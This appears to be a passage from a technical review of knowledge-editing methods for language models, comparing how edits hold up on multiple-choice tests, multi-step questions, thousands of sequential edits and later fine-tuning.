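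| Method | Wrote the new answer | Chose the new answer | Passage supports the old answer | Passage supports the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 |

RLEdit is the clearest case of surface compliance. It made the new answer to the plain question, on average, about 3,500 times as probable as the old one (a difference of 8.17 in log-probability). But the model chose the new answer less than half the time.

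Text in the prompt can easily bring back a model's old answer after an edit. Before any editing, Gu and colleagues had the model write passages supporting its original answers. For example, when asked who discovered 14 Irene, an asteroid that John Russell Hind found in 1851, the model had answered "Aubert", and its passage describes 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope. With passages like this in the prompt, the AlphaEdit model's rate of choosing the new answer fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0%.

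That isn't necessarily a fault in the edit. The prompt told the model to use the given information as well as its own knowledge, and Context-DPO rewards following the passage. But it means that an edit gives little protection if a system retrieves outdated documents.

### Does multiple choice measure belief?

Gu and colleagues treat a choice between two answers as a better sign of what the model has learned than free text. They argue that an edit can teach a model to complete a sentence by rote, whereas a choice tests the new fact directly against the old one. The test also took under a minute, while a judge model took almost 11 hours to grade answers one at a time.

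But in a multiple-choice test the model answers with a letter, and an edit that makes "Hind" more likely after "14 Irene" doesn't directly make "B" more likely when "Hind" is option B. A wrong choice may therefore show only that the edit doesn't carry over to this format.

Choosing the new answer doesn't always show that the edit worked, either. The unedited model chose it 33.7% of the time, perhaps because it could recognise a name such as Hind's that it had failed to recall. The prompt also affects the choice. In a separate check on the unedited model, swapping the order of the answers made little difference, but adding the option "I am uncertain" raised the share choosing the new answer from about 40% to about 50%. If the model had fixed preferences, an extra option could not raise the share of either existing answer. RLEdit's lead over the unedited model is about eight points, no larger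 than the effect of adding that option.

So multiple choice is better seen as a different test than as a more accurate one. A model can pass a free-text test by repeating the new answer automatically, and it can fail a multiple-choice test just because the format changed. Someone who had really learned who discovered 14 Irene would pass both, so passing both on the same fact is stronger evidence of learning than passing either alone. AlphaEdit's nearly equal averages don't quite show this agreement, because the model may have passed the two tests on different facts.

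### Questions that take several steps

Whether the model can reason from the new fact matters more in practice to most users. In HalluEditBench, most editing methods made the model worse at multi-step questions.

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, found a similar failure in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They used 341 false facts from MQuAKE and kept only test questions the model could answer with its old knowledge. After AlphaEdit, Qwen gave the new answer to 97.6% of direct questions but answered only 17.6% of multi-step questions correctly.

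Another of their edits makes an invented politician, Marek Lepp, the president of Estonia. A multi-step question asks who is head of state of Toomas Hendrik Ilves's country. The edit changes what the model does when it reads the name "Estonia", which the question never mentions. The model has to work out "Estonia" internally, and it may do so only in layers after those AlphaEdit changed, too late for the edit to have an effect.

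Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* by tracing 100 two-step questions through GPT-2 Large, a small early model. A two-step example relied on many more components than a one-step question, with most of the additional ones in the middle and later layers. The attention heads most important for the intermediate step tended to come before those most important for the final answer. An edit that changes only the earlier lookup leaves this later processing unchanged.

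### The model recalls the edit and calls it fictional

Reasoning in writing before answering did not help Qwen use facts edited with AlphaEdit. Its accuracy on multi-step questions was 14.2%, and its accuracy on direct questions fell from 97.6% to 35.5%. Reasoning should have helped, because a model that writes "Estonia" can then look up the fact as if the question had named the country. In the Estonian example, Qwen correctly identified the country but then answered Alar Karis, who actually became president in 2021.

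With a different training method, Gao and colleagues saw the model recall an edited fact and then reject it. One edit made Swedish the official language of Japan. Asked for the official language of the country *Naruto*'s author comes from, the model identified the author as Japanese and derived the answer Swedish. It then output that "in reality" the language is Japanese, and gave that as its final answer. In another case, it recalled an edited marriage, added that this "should be fictional", and answered with the real spouse.

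This version of the model had trained only on final answers. It got 89.0% of the multi-step questions right when it answered immediately and 43.6% when it reasoned first. With the same training, Llama 3.1-70B, which writes much shorter reasoning, dropped only from 84.8% to 78.3%. Longer reasoning seems to give a model more opportunities to detect that the new fact contradicts its other knowledge.

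It's hard to call this a defect when the edit claims that people in Japan speak Swedish. The same training worked well on plausible updates, such as a new company head, with 93.8% accuracy without reasoning and 94.4% with it. The risk is with real corrections that sound unlikely. AlphaEdit's failure is more serious because it also affected plausible updates. With reasoning, Qwen answered only 17.5% of direct questions about them correctly.

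Models that reason about images can reject edits in the same way. In one test in *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the edit labels a picture of the central library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit looked almost perfect under teacher forcing, but when the model wrote freely, it correctly identified the building in its reasoning and explicitly rejected the edit, which is sensible because the picture contradicts it.

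Some edits damaged the model's reasoning. After editing with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, Vision-R1, the reasoning model in these tests, never produced its usual format of reasoning followed by an answer. Huang and colleagues avoid this by keeping edits in a searchable store and training the model, with SFT and then GRPO, to rely on a retrieved fact even when the image contradicts it. In 96.9% of conflicting cases, the trained model gave the new answer and cited the new fact in its written reasoning, but this doesn't prove that the fact determined the answer.

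### Training on a story instead of a sentence

Gao and colleagues argue that models fail to use edited facts because they never practise using them. Their remedy has three steps:

1. Gemini 3, a Google model, writes a short news story that explains the new fact. For an edit that moves the invention of baseball to Japan, the story reports that archaeologists have found a rulebook from 1630.
2. The model being edited writes questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. If the new head of McDonald's is the fictional Robert Sterling, one question asks for the slogan of the company Sterling leads.
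3. A copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its prompt. The model being edited, which usually doesn't see the story, trains to match the copy's output.

The last step is called context distillation because it moves information from the prompt into the weights. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B when it reasoned before answering. Each cell gives the percentage correct on direct questions, then on multi-step questions. "Reasoning" means the training targets included the copy's reasoning as well as its answers.

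| Method | Plausible updates | MQuAKE's false facts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 17.5 / 3.6 | 35.5 / 14.2 |
| SFT on direct questions | 96.5 / 83.5 | 99.3 / 27.1 |
| Stories, direct questions, answers only | 98.2 / 92.0 | 75.5 / 41.8 |
| Stories, direct questions, reasoning | 100 / 44.4 | 99.4 / 60.8 |
| Stories, multi-step questions, answers only | 98.2 / 94.4 | 72.3 / 43.6 |
| Stories, multi-step questions, reasoning | 100 / 89.8 | 97.9 / 83.0 |
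| Exact facts supplied in the prompt | 100 / 97.5 | 98.8 / 93.5 |

On MQuAKE, practising multi-step questions with written reasoning raised accuracy to 83.0%, far above the other training methods. On plausible updates, this practice made little difference. Without it, training on stories and direct questions reached 92.0%, and even plain SFT reached 83.5%. After SFT, the model often stopped writing out its reasoning. This may partly explain SFT's high scores on direct questions, since written reasoning could have led the model away from the new fact.

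The story was essential when the training targets included reasoning. When Gao and colleagues replaced the story with a bare statement of the fact, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 4.0% on MQuAKE's multi-step questions and from 97.9% to 2.2% on direct questions. The copy that supplied the reasoning had expressed doubt about the bare statements, with remarks such as "That's conflicting with what I know", and the edited model learned to express the same doubt.

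Training took about 0.26 GPU-hours per MQuAKE fact, or nearly 90 GPU-hours for all 341. It also changed some answers that should have stayed the same. Accuracy on questions about neighbouring facts fell from 96.5% to 87.1%, though with AlphaEdit it was lower, at 80.5%.

### Training only the parts that carry the fact

Zhao and colleagues propose a different remedy, MCircKE, which changes the parts of the network that a multi-step question relies on. To find these parts, they compare two prompts that differ only in the person named. One asks who is head of state of the country where the football coach Fernando Santos is a citizen, and the other asks the same about Lionel Messi. They estimate how much each connection in the network contributes to the difference between the two answers, and select the few thousand that contribute most. They then train small LoRA matrices only in the parts that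 these connections link.

In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 61.5% on direct questions and 12.5% on multi-step ones. MCircKE scored 73.9% and 49.0% on the same questions. CaKE, an earlier method that trains on extra multi-step examples, scored 76.7% and 40.5%. In GPT-J, MCircKE's lead over CaKE on multi-step questions shrank to three points, 59.3% against 56.3%.

A test on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large suggests that the choice of which connections to train matters. Training the selected connections gave 67.7% on multi-step questions, compared with 39.3% for training the whole model, 26.0% for training only the feed-forward layers and 15.1% for training randomly selected connections. The feed-forward result fits the idea that changing the layers where a model looks up a fact isn't enough to make it use the new fact.

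However, the method finds the connections using a multi-step prompt built from the chain of facts in the benchmark case, which is a significant hint about which kind of consequence matters. Someone correcting a fact in a real model can't list every question that might depend on it. Zhao and colleagues also tested only one edit at a time, and most of their results come from models that are small and old by 2026 standards.

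### Putting the facts in the prompt

In Gao and colleagues' comparison, a prompt containing exactly the right facts scored 93.5% on MQuAKE's multi-step questions, and no training method beat it. RippleCoT, which has to retrieve the relevant edits first and also adds worked examples to the prompt, scored 83.2%, almost the same as training on stories. It needed no training for each new fact, but its prompts averaged 775 tokens instead of 32.

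A model can also fail to use facts given in the prompt when a problem takes several steps. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, built 1,500 problems in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They broke each problem into the facts it requires and asked the model about each fact ten times to find out which ones it lacked. They then compared its answers to the full problem with and without the missing facts in the prompt.

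For example, a model might still give Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister. The prompt contains the updated fact, that Keir Starmer is prime minister, and a question about where the prime minister's spouse was born. In a programming problem, the missing fact might be that a newer version of a software library has replaced a function the model learned.

Supplying the correct facts helped surprisingly little, and sometimes the models did worse than with no facts. Performance also fell as the prompt included more facts. Feng and colleagues identify two causes. Sometimes the model's reasoning left out a supplied fact, and sometimes it included every fact but still reached a wrong conclusion. An editing method that stores facts more securely would not fix the second problem.

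The tests differ in difficulty, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 93.5% that Qwen3-32B achieved. Gao and colleagues used questions the model had already shown it could reason through, and gave it only the facts it needed. Feng and colleagues' problems require about four or five facts each, and in some tests the prompt included facts meant for other problems. Their open models were smaller too, with 1 to 11 billion parameters, but they also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini.

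## What happens to a model after many edits or further training?

An organisation that corrects a model's facts will keep finding new errors to fix, and it will probably train the model on something else eventually. New edits and further training can both undo earlier edits or damage abilities that nobody meant to change.

### How one edit undoes another

In the two-dimensional example, the Space Needle edit also moved the output for a second landmark, with the key (0.6, 0.8), to (0, 1.4). If a developer now edits that landmark to produce (1, 0), the gap is (1, −1.4), and with C still the identity, the row is the landmark's key. The Space Needle's key has a dot product of 0.6 with that row, so its output moves by 0.6 × (1, −1.4) = (0.6, −0.84). The second edit works, but it undoes most of the first by moving the Space Needle's output from (0, 1), where the first edit had put it, to (0.6,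 0.16).

Each edit shifts every fact whose key isn't at right angles to the new fact's key. One shift is usually too small to change an answer, but after a thousand edits a fact has accumulated a thousand shifts, which don't reliably cancel.

An editor can reduce this by treating earlier edits as knowledge to protect. If the developer counts the Space Needle's key nine extra times in C when making the second edit, the Space Needle's output moves only to about (0.09, 0.88).

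Researchers disagree about why many edits eventually break the whole model. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) splits each weight matrix of Llama-3-8B into directions ranked by strength. It finds that accumulated edits corrupt the strongest directions, on which general ability depends. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the weak point in directions where the model's normal signals are tiny, so even a small edit is relatively large. Both could be right, since the first paper analyzes the weights and the second analyzes the signals passing through them.

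### Limits of the early methods

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested edited models on general knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and reading. With most methods, Llama-2-7B kept its scores for fewer than 20 edits. Only a few methods, such as PMET (a relative of MEMIT), preserved them for hundreds of edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

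Li and colleagues also concluded that a few dozen edits weaken a model's safety, but their evidence is thin. They used TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, in which the model classifies statements as toxic or not. Neither measures whether a model refuses a dangerous request. Many scores rose again at 100 edits, which the paper attributes to damage inside the model rather than to better behaviour. A model that has begun to answer at random can gain points on a test with only two possible answers.

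In the QAEdit experiments, Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another and scored the results with their realistic test. Across six methods and three models, the edited models answered about 10% of the edited questions correctly on average. FT-M, which fine-tunes one layer, averaged 40.5%, while the other five methods averaged about 3%. ROME and MEMIT never scored above 0.2%.

On Llama-3-8B, FT-M got 22.9% of the edited questions right but preserved only 0.4% of the model's answers to unrelated ones. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers, because its memory is separate from the weights, but it got at most 2.2% of the edits right.

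Yang and colleagues also used MEMIT to edit 100 facts into Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20, retesting the earlier batches each time. Success on the first batch fell sharply as later batches were added, and each new batch was less successful than the one before.

### Why protected facts still move

AlphaEdit's projection should prevent much of this, since it allows only updates at right angles to the protected keys. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues measured how far those keys' outputs moved over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. The movement, which they call knowledge leakage, kept growing and was often larger than with MEMIT, which has no such projection.

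This happens because AlphaEdit treats very small components of its sampled keys as zero. Each edit therefore slightly changes knowledge it was meant to preserve, and over thousands of edits these changes add up to a large one.

BetaEdit makes two changes. It restores MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old knowledge, which AlphaEdit had dropped as unnecessary, and it extends the projection to cover the keys of earlier edits as well as the original ones. The update is

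Δ = R K₁ᵀP (λ₂I + (K₁K₁ᵀ + C)P)⁻¹

where C = λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ + K_pK_pᵀ. K₀ holds the keys of the original knowledge, K_p those of all earlier edits, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the protection and the limit on the update's size. P now projects away from everything in C. Recomputing P is slow, so the method does it only once every 1,000 edits.

Protecting earlier edits also preserves the model's general ability. Liu and colleagues prove that it makes the total change to the weights smaller if the separate updates don't oppose each other. In one test, after 2,000 edits without this protection, Llama-3-8B gave none of the new answers and scored 10.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. With the protection, it gave 95.6% of the new answers and scored 59.8.

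The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded on Llama-3-8B after 300, 5,000 and 10,000 single edits. All three methods protected earlier edits in some way.

| Method | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 / 87.1 / 0 | 98.5 / 97.0 / 93.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 / 0 / 0 | 86.0 / 84.2 / 0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 / 89.0 / 73.2 | 98.0 / 97.4 / 96.6 |

BetaEdit lasts longest, though MEMIT is close behind on ZsRE. These figures measure whether the new answer was the model's top prediction, which is an easier test than QAEdit's. The model also lost unrelated facts. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, its score on them had fallen from 21.8% to 10.2%.

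The method may also struggle when many edits are placed at the same word, which could matter more in practice. It normally places each edit at the subject's name, and nearly every edit in the test sets has a different subject. When Liu and colleagues instead placed edits at the last word of the prompt, which many prompts share, only 54.7% of 300 edits worked, and by 2,000 edits the model was useless. They expect similar trouble when several edits concern one subject, such as when a company changes both its head and its headquarters.

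Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, avoid the sample by using the null space of the weight matrix itself. They note that preparing AlphaEdit's statistics for Llama-3-8B takes about 56 hours on one high-end GPU. They prove that directions the training data never used lie in this null space. But it may also contain directions that stored facts do use, so this protection is approximate too.

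### Damage that exam scores miss

A model that keeps its exam scores may still have changed in ways that affect how faithfully it uses sources. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then asked it about facts that no edit had touched. Each prompt contained three retrieved documents: one correct, one out of date and one deliberately misleading.

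The unedited model answered 59.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 45.4% after editing with MEMIT and 47.1% after cautious LoRA training. The LoRA version's MMLU accuracy was unchanged at 62.75%. The model's confidence also became a less reliable sign of whether it was right. In a related test of whether it should believe a passage or its own memory, the error rate among the most confident quarter of its decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

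Random weight changes of about the same size did almost no harm, so the content of the edits seems to matter. But the LoRA version was also damaged in other ways, since its perplexity on ordinary text had roughly tripled. The test is also harsher than normal use, because every question came with two bad documents.

Anand also found that three of five combinations of model and editing method reduced the model to guessing on MMLU, including AlphaEdit on this same Qwen model. All three still scored 100% on the edited facts, and their results on the usual check of neighbouring facts looked normal. A developer who ran only these standard editing tests would have missed the damage.

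### Three facts, two orders of training

The strongest evidence against this pessimistic view comes from plain fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on QAEdit, argue that earlier studies got poor results from fine-tuning because they trained on the facts in the wrong order.

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola, that El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, and that Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Editing studies usually train depth-first, which means they repeat the first fact until the model has learned it, then do the same with the second and the third, without returning to earlier facts. Training on the third fact can overwrite the first, and the model gets no further training to restore it.

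Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning it takes one small step on each of the three facts and then repeats, perhaps in a different order. If the step on the fact about Pachocki weakens the one about Coppola, the next round repairs it, and training settles on weights that work for all three.

The table compares the depth-first and breadth-first methods on Llama-3-8B with 1,000 ZsRE facts. Each cell gives the depth-first result first. General ability is the average score on five standard tests, and the unedited model scored 57.3%.

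| Method | New answer | Reworded question | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 75.3% → 99.7% | 67.2% → 91.8% | 28.3% → 39.3% |
| AdaLoRA (a variant of LoRA) | 3.8% → 90.5% | 3.3% → 69.7% | 44.8% → 49.9% |

To see where the depth-first failures came from, the researchers split the 1,000 facts into five groups. After depth-first training with FT-M, the model recalled 96% of the facts in the last group but only 51% of those in the first. With breadth-first training, it recalled at least 97% of the facts in every group.

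General ability was still well below its starting level. The researchers remedied this with another standard practice, averaging the training signal over a batch of facts before each step instead of adjusting the weights after every fact. They also tried training 160 different places in Llama-3-8B, and nearly all of them could take in the new facts, which is more evidence against a single storage site. They chose a matrix in layer 22 because training it did little harm elsewhere.

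After 3,000 ZsRE edits with the resulting method, LocFT-BF, the model gave 99.0% of the new answers and scored 57.0% on general ability. With AlphaEdit, it gave 64.5% of the new answers. After LocFT-BF was used to edit 100,000 facts in Qwen2.5-72B, that model gave 99.8% of the new answers, and its general ability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

Teacher forcing doesn't explain these scores, because the researchers used the QAEdit procedure, in which the model writes its own answer. For every method they compared, they also ended each training answer with a stop marker, which deals with the false or repetitive additions that had spoiled many QAEdit answers.

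The 72-billion-parameter model, though, answered only 57.6% of reworded questions correctly. The experiments included no multi-step questions, so they don't show whether the model can reason from what it learned. They also replaced the usual check on neighbouring facts with broad exams, which could easily miss a changed answer about Trinidad's capital.

### What is left of editing?

LocFT-BF is hard to tell apart from ordinary training. It uses the standard loss and order, and it needs all the facts at once, so the "100,000 sequential edits" in the paper are one large batch. When a new correction arrives, the developer adds it to the full list and trains on the list again. At the reported 0.27 seconds per fact, a list of 3,000 takes about 14 minutes, so it makes sense to collect corrections and apply them together.

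The only part of editing that remains is the choice of a single matrix, and how much this helps depends on the model. Fine-tuning all the weights on 3,000 ZsRE facts cut Llama-3-8B's general ability from 57.3% to 40.4%, and Mistral-7B's from 44.8% to 16.1%. The paper calls this damage catastrophic, but Qwen2.5-7B lost no general ability (59.1% after fine-tuning, compared with 58.5% before) and answered reworded questions better than it did with LocFT-BF.

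Work on locate-then-edit methods has reached a similar result. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) presents a method for making edits one at a time that produces exactly the same weights as making them all in one batch, and it still works after tens of thousands of edits. To guarantee identical weights, the developer has to compute every edit's key and target from the original model, and so has to keep a copy of it. The guarantee also covers only edits to one layer, or to several layers with independent targets.

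In both cases, the developer keeps the original model and a list of corrections, and can rebuild the edited model from them.

### Later training erases edits

Edits that survive further editing may still be lost when the model is trained again. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 false facts into Llama-3-8B, then fine-tuned it on general instructions with any text related to those facts removed. The model kept 37.4% of the facts edited with ROME, 63.4% of those edited by fine-tuning one layer, and 81.5% of those edited with MALMEN, a hypernetwork method like MEND.

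For comparison, the model retained about 82% of a set of facts it had learned in pretraining. Most of the loss had happened during editing, and the later training had little effect on these facts, so the comparison doesn't show that MALMEN's edits are as durable as natural knowledge.

When further training erases an edit, the old answer doesn't come back. Wen and Zhang changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple in GPT-2 XL, and the model then gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. The edit had removed the original fact, so when two passes of training on unrelated web text removed the replacement, the model's top answers were Intel, Nokia and Google.

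In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training. AlphaEdit's success on 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-2-7B dropped from 93.2% to 50.5% after LoRA training on commonsense questions, and to 24.4% when the training updated all the weights. They conclude that AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile than MEMIT's, but MEMIT started much lower in the same LoRA test and still ended slightly lower, falling from 51.4% to 46.5%. More edits survived in GPT-J, where MEMIT's success fell from 99.1% to 84.5%.

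The two studies seem to disagree about how to protect an edit. Wen and Zhang edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL and then trained only the layers after the 40th of its 48, and the edits lasted as well as natural facts. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers erased more edits than training all the layers. A possible reason is that an edit responds to a particular key, which is produced by the layers before the edited one. Cheng and colleagues froze only the edited layers, so training could still change the key, whereas Wen and Zhang also froze the earlier layers.

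Erasing an edit is sometimes desirable, such as when somebody has planted a malicious one in a public model. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that further fine-tuning will often remove such an edit, but not reliably.

### Changing a fact and changing it back

Facts change more than once, and corrections are sometimes wrong. Gu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the same 1,000 questions three times, first to the true answer, then to a false one, then back to the true one. For example, the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene was set to John Russell Hind, then Karl Ludwig Harding, then Hind again. After each round, they measured how often the model picked the answer from the latest edit on their multiple-choice test.

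| Method | True answer | False answer | True answer again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

The unedited model picked the true answer 33.7% of the time, more often than it did after three rounds of editing with RLEdit. With AlphaEdit, restoring the true answer worked far less well than inserting it the first time.

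Gu and colleagues attribute this to residue from the conflicting edits, which they say permanently reduces how far a change can be reversed. They may be right, but by the third round the model had received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and the number of edits alone could cause a similar decline. Comparing it with a model that had received 3,000 edits to different facts would distinguish the two explanations. A developer who still has the original weights can avoid the problem by correcting the list of edits and rebuilding the model from those weights, so that it learns "Hind" only once.

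### Align first, edit last

These results suggest finishing alignment training before making any edits, because later training may erase many of the corrections. Wen and Zhang's instruction data came from the collection used for Tulu-3's SFT stage, so their experiment resembles editing a pretrained model and then starting to align it. Neither their study nor Cheng and colleagues' tested DPO or online reinforcement learning after editing, but those methods change the same weights, and there is no obvious reason they would leave edits intact.

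Editing last is also risky, because no further training follows to repair what the edits break. Anand's results are a strong reason to repeat the tests of document use after editing, and Li and colleagues' evidence, though weaker, is reason enough to repeat the safety tests. After the next retraining, the developer has to check which corrections the new model still needs and apply those again.
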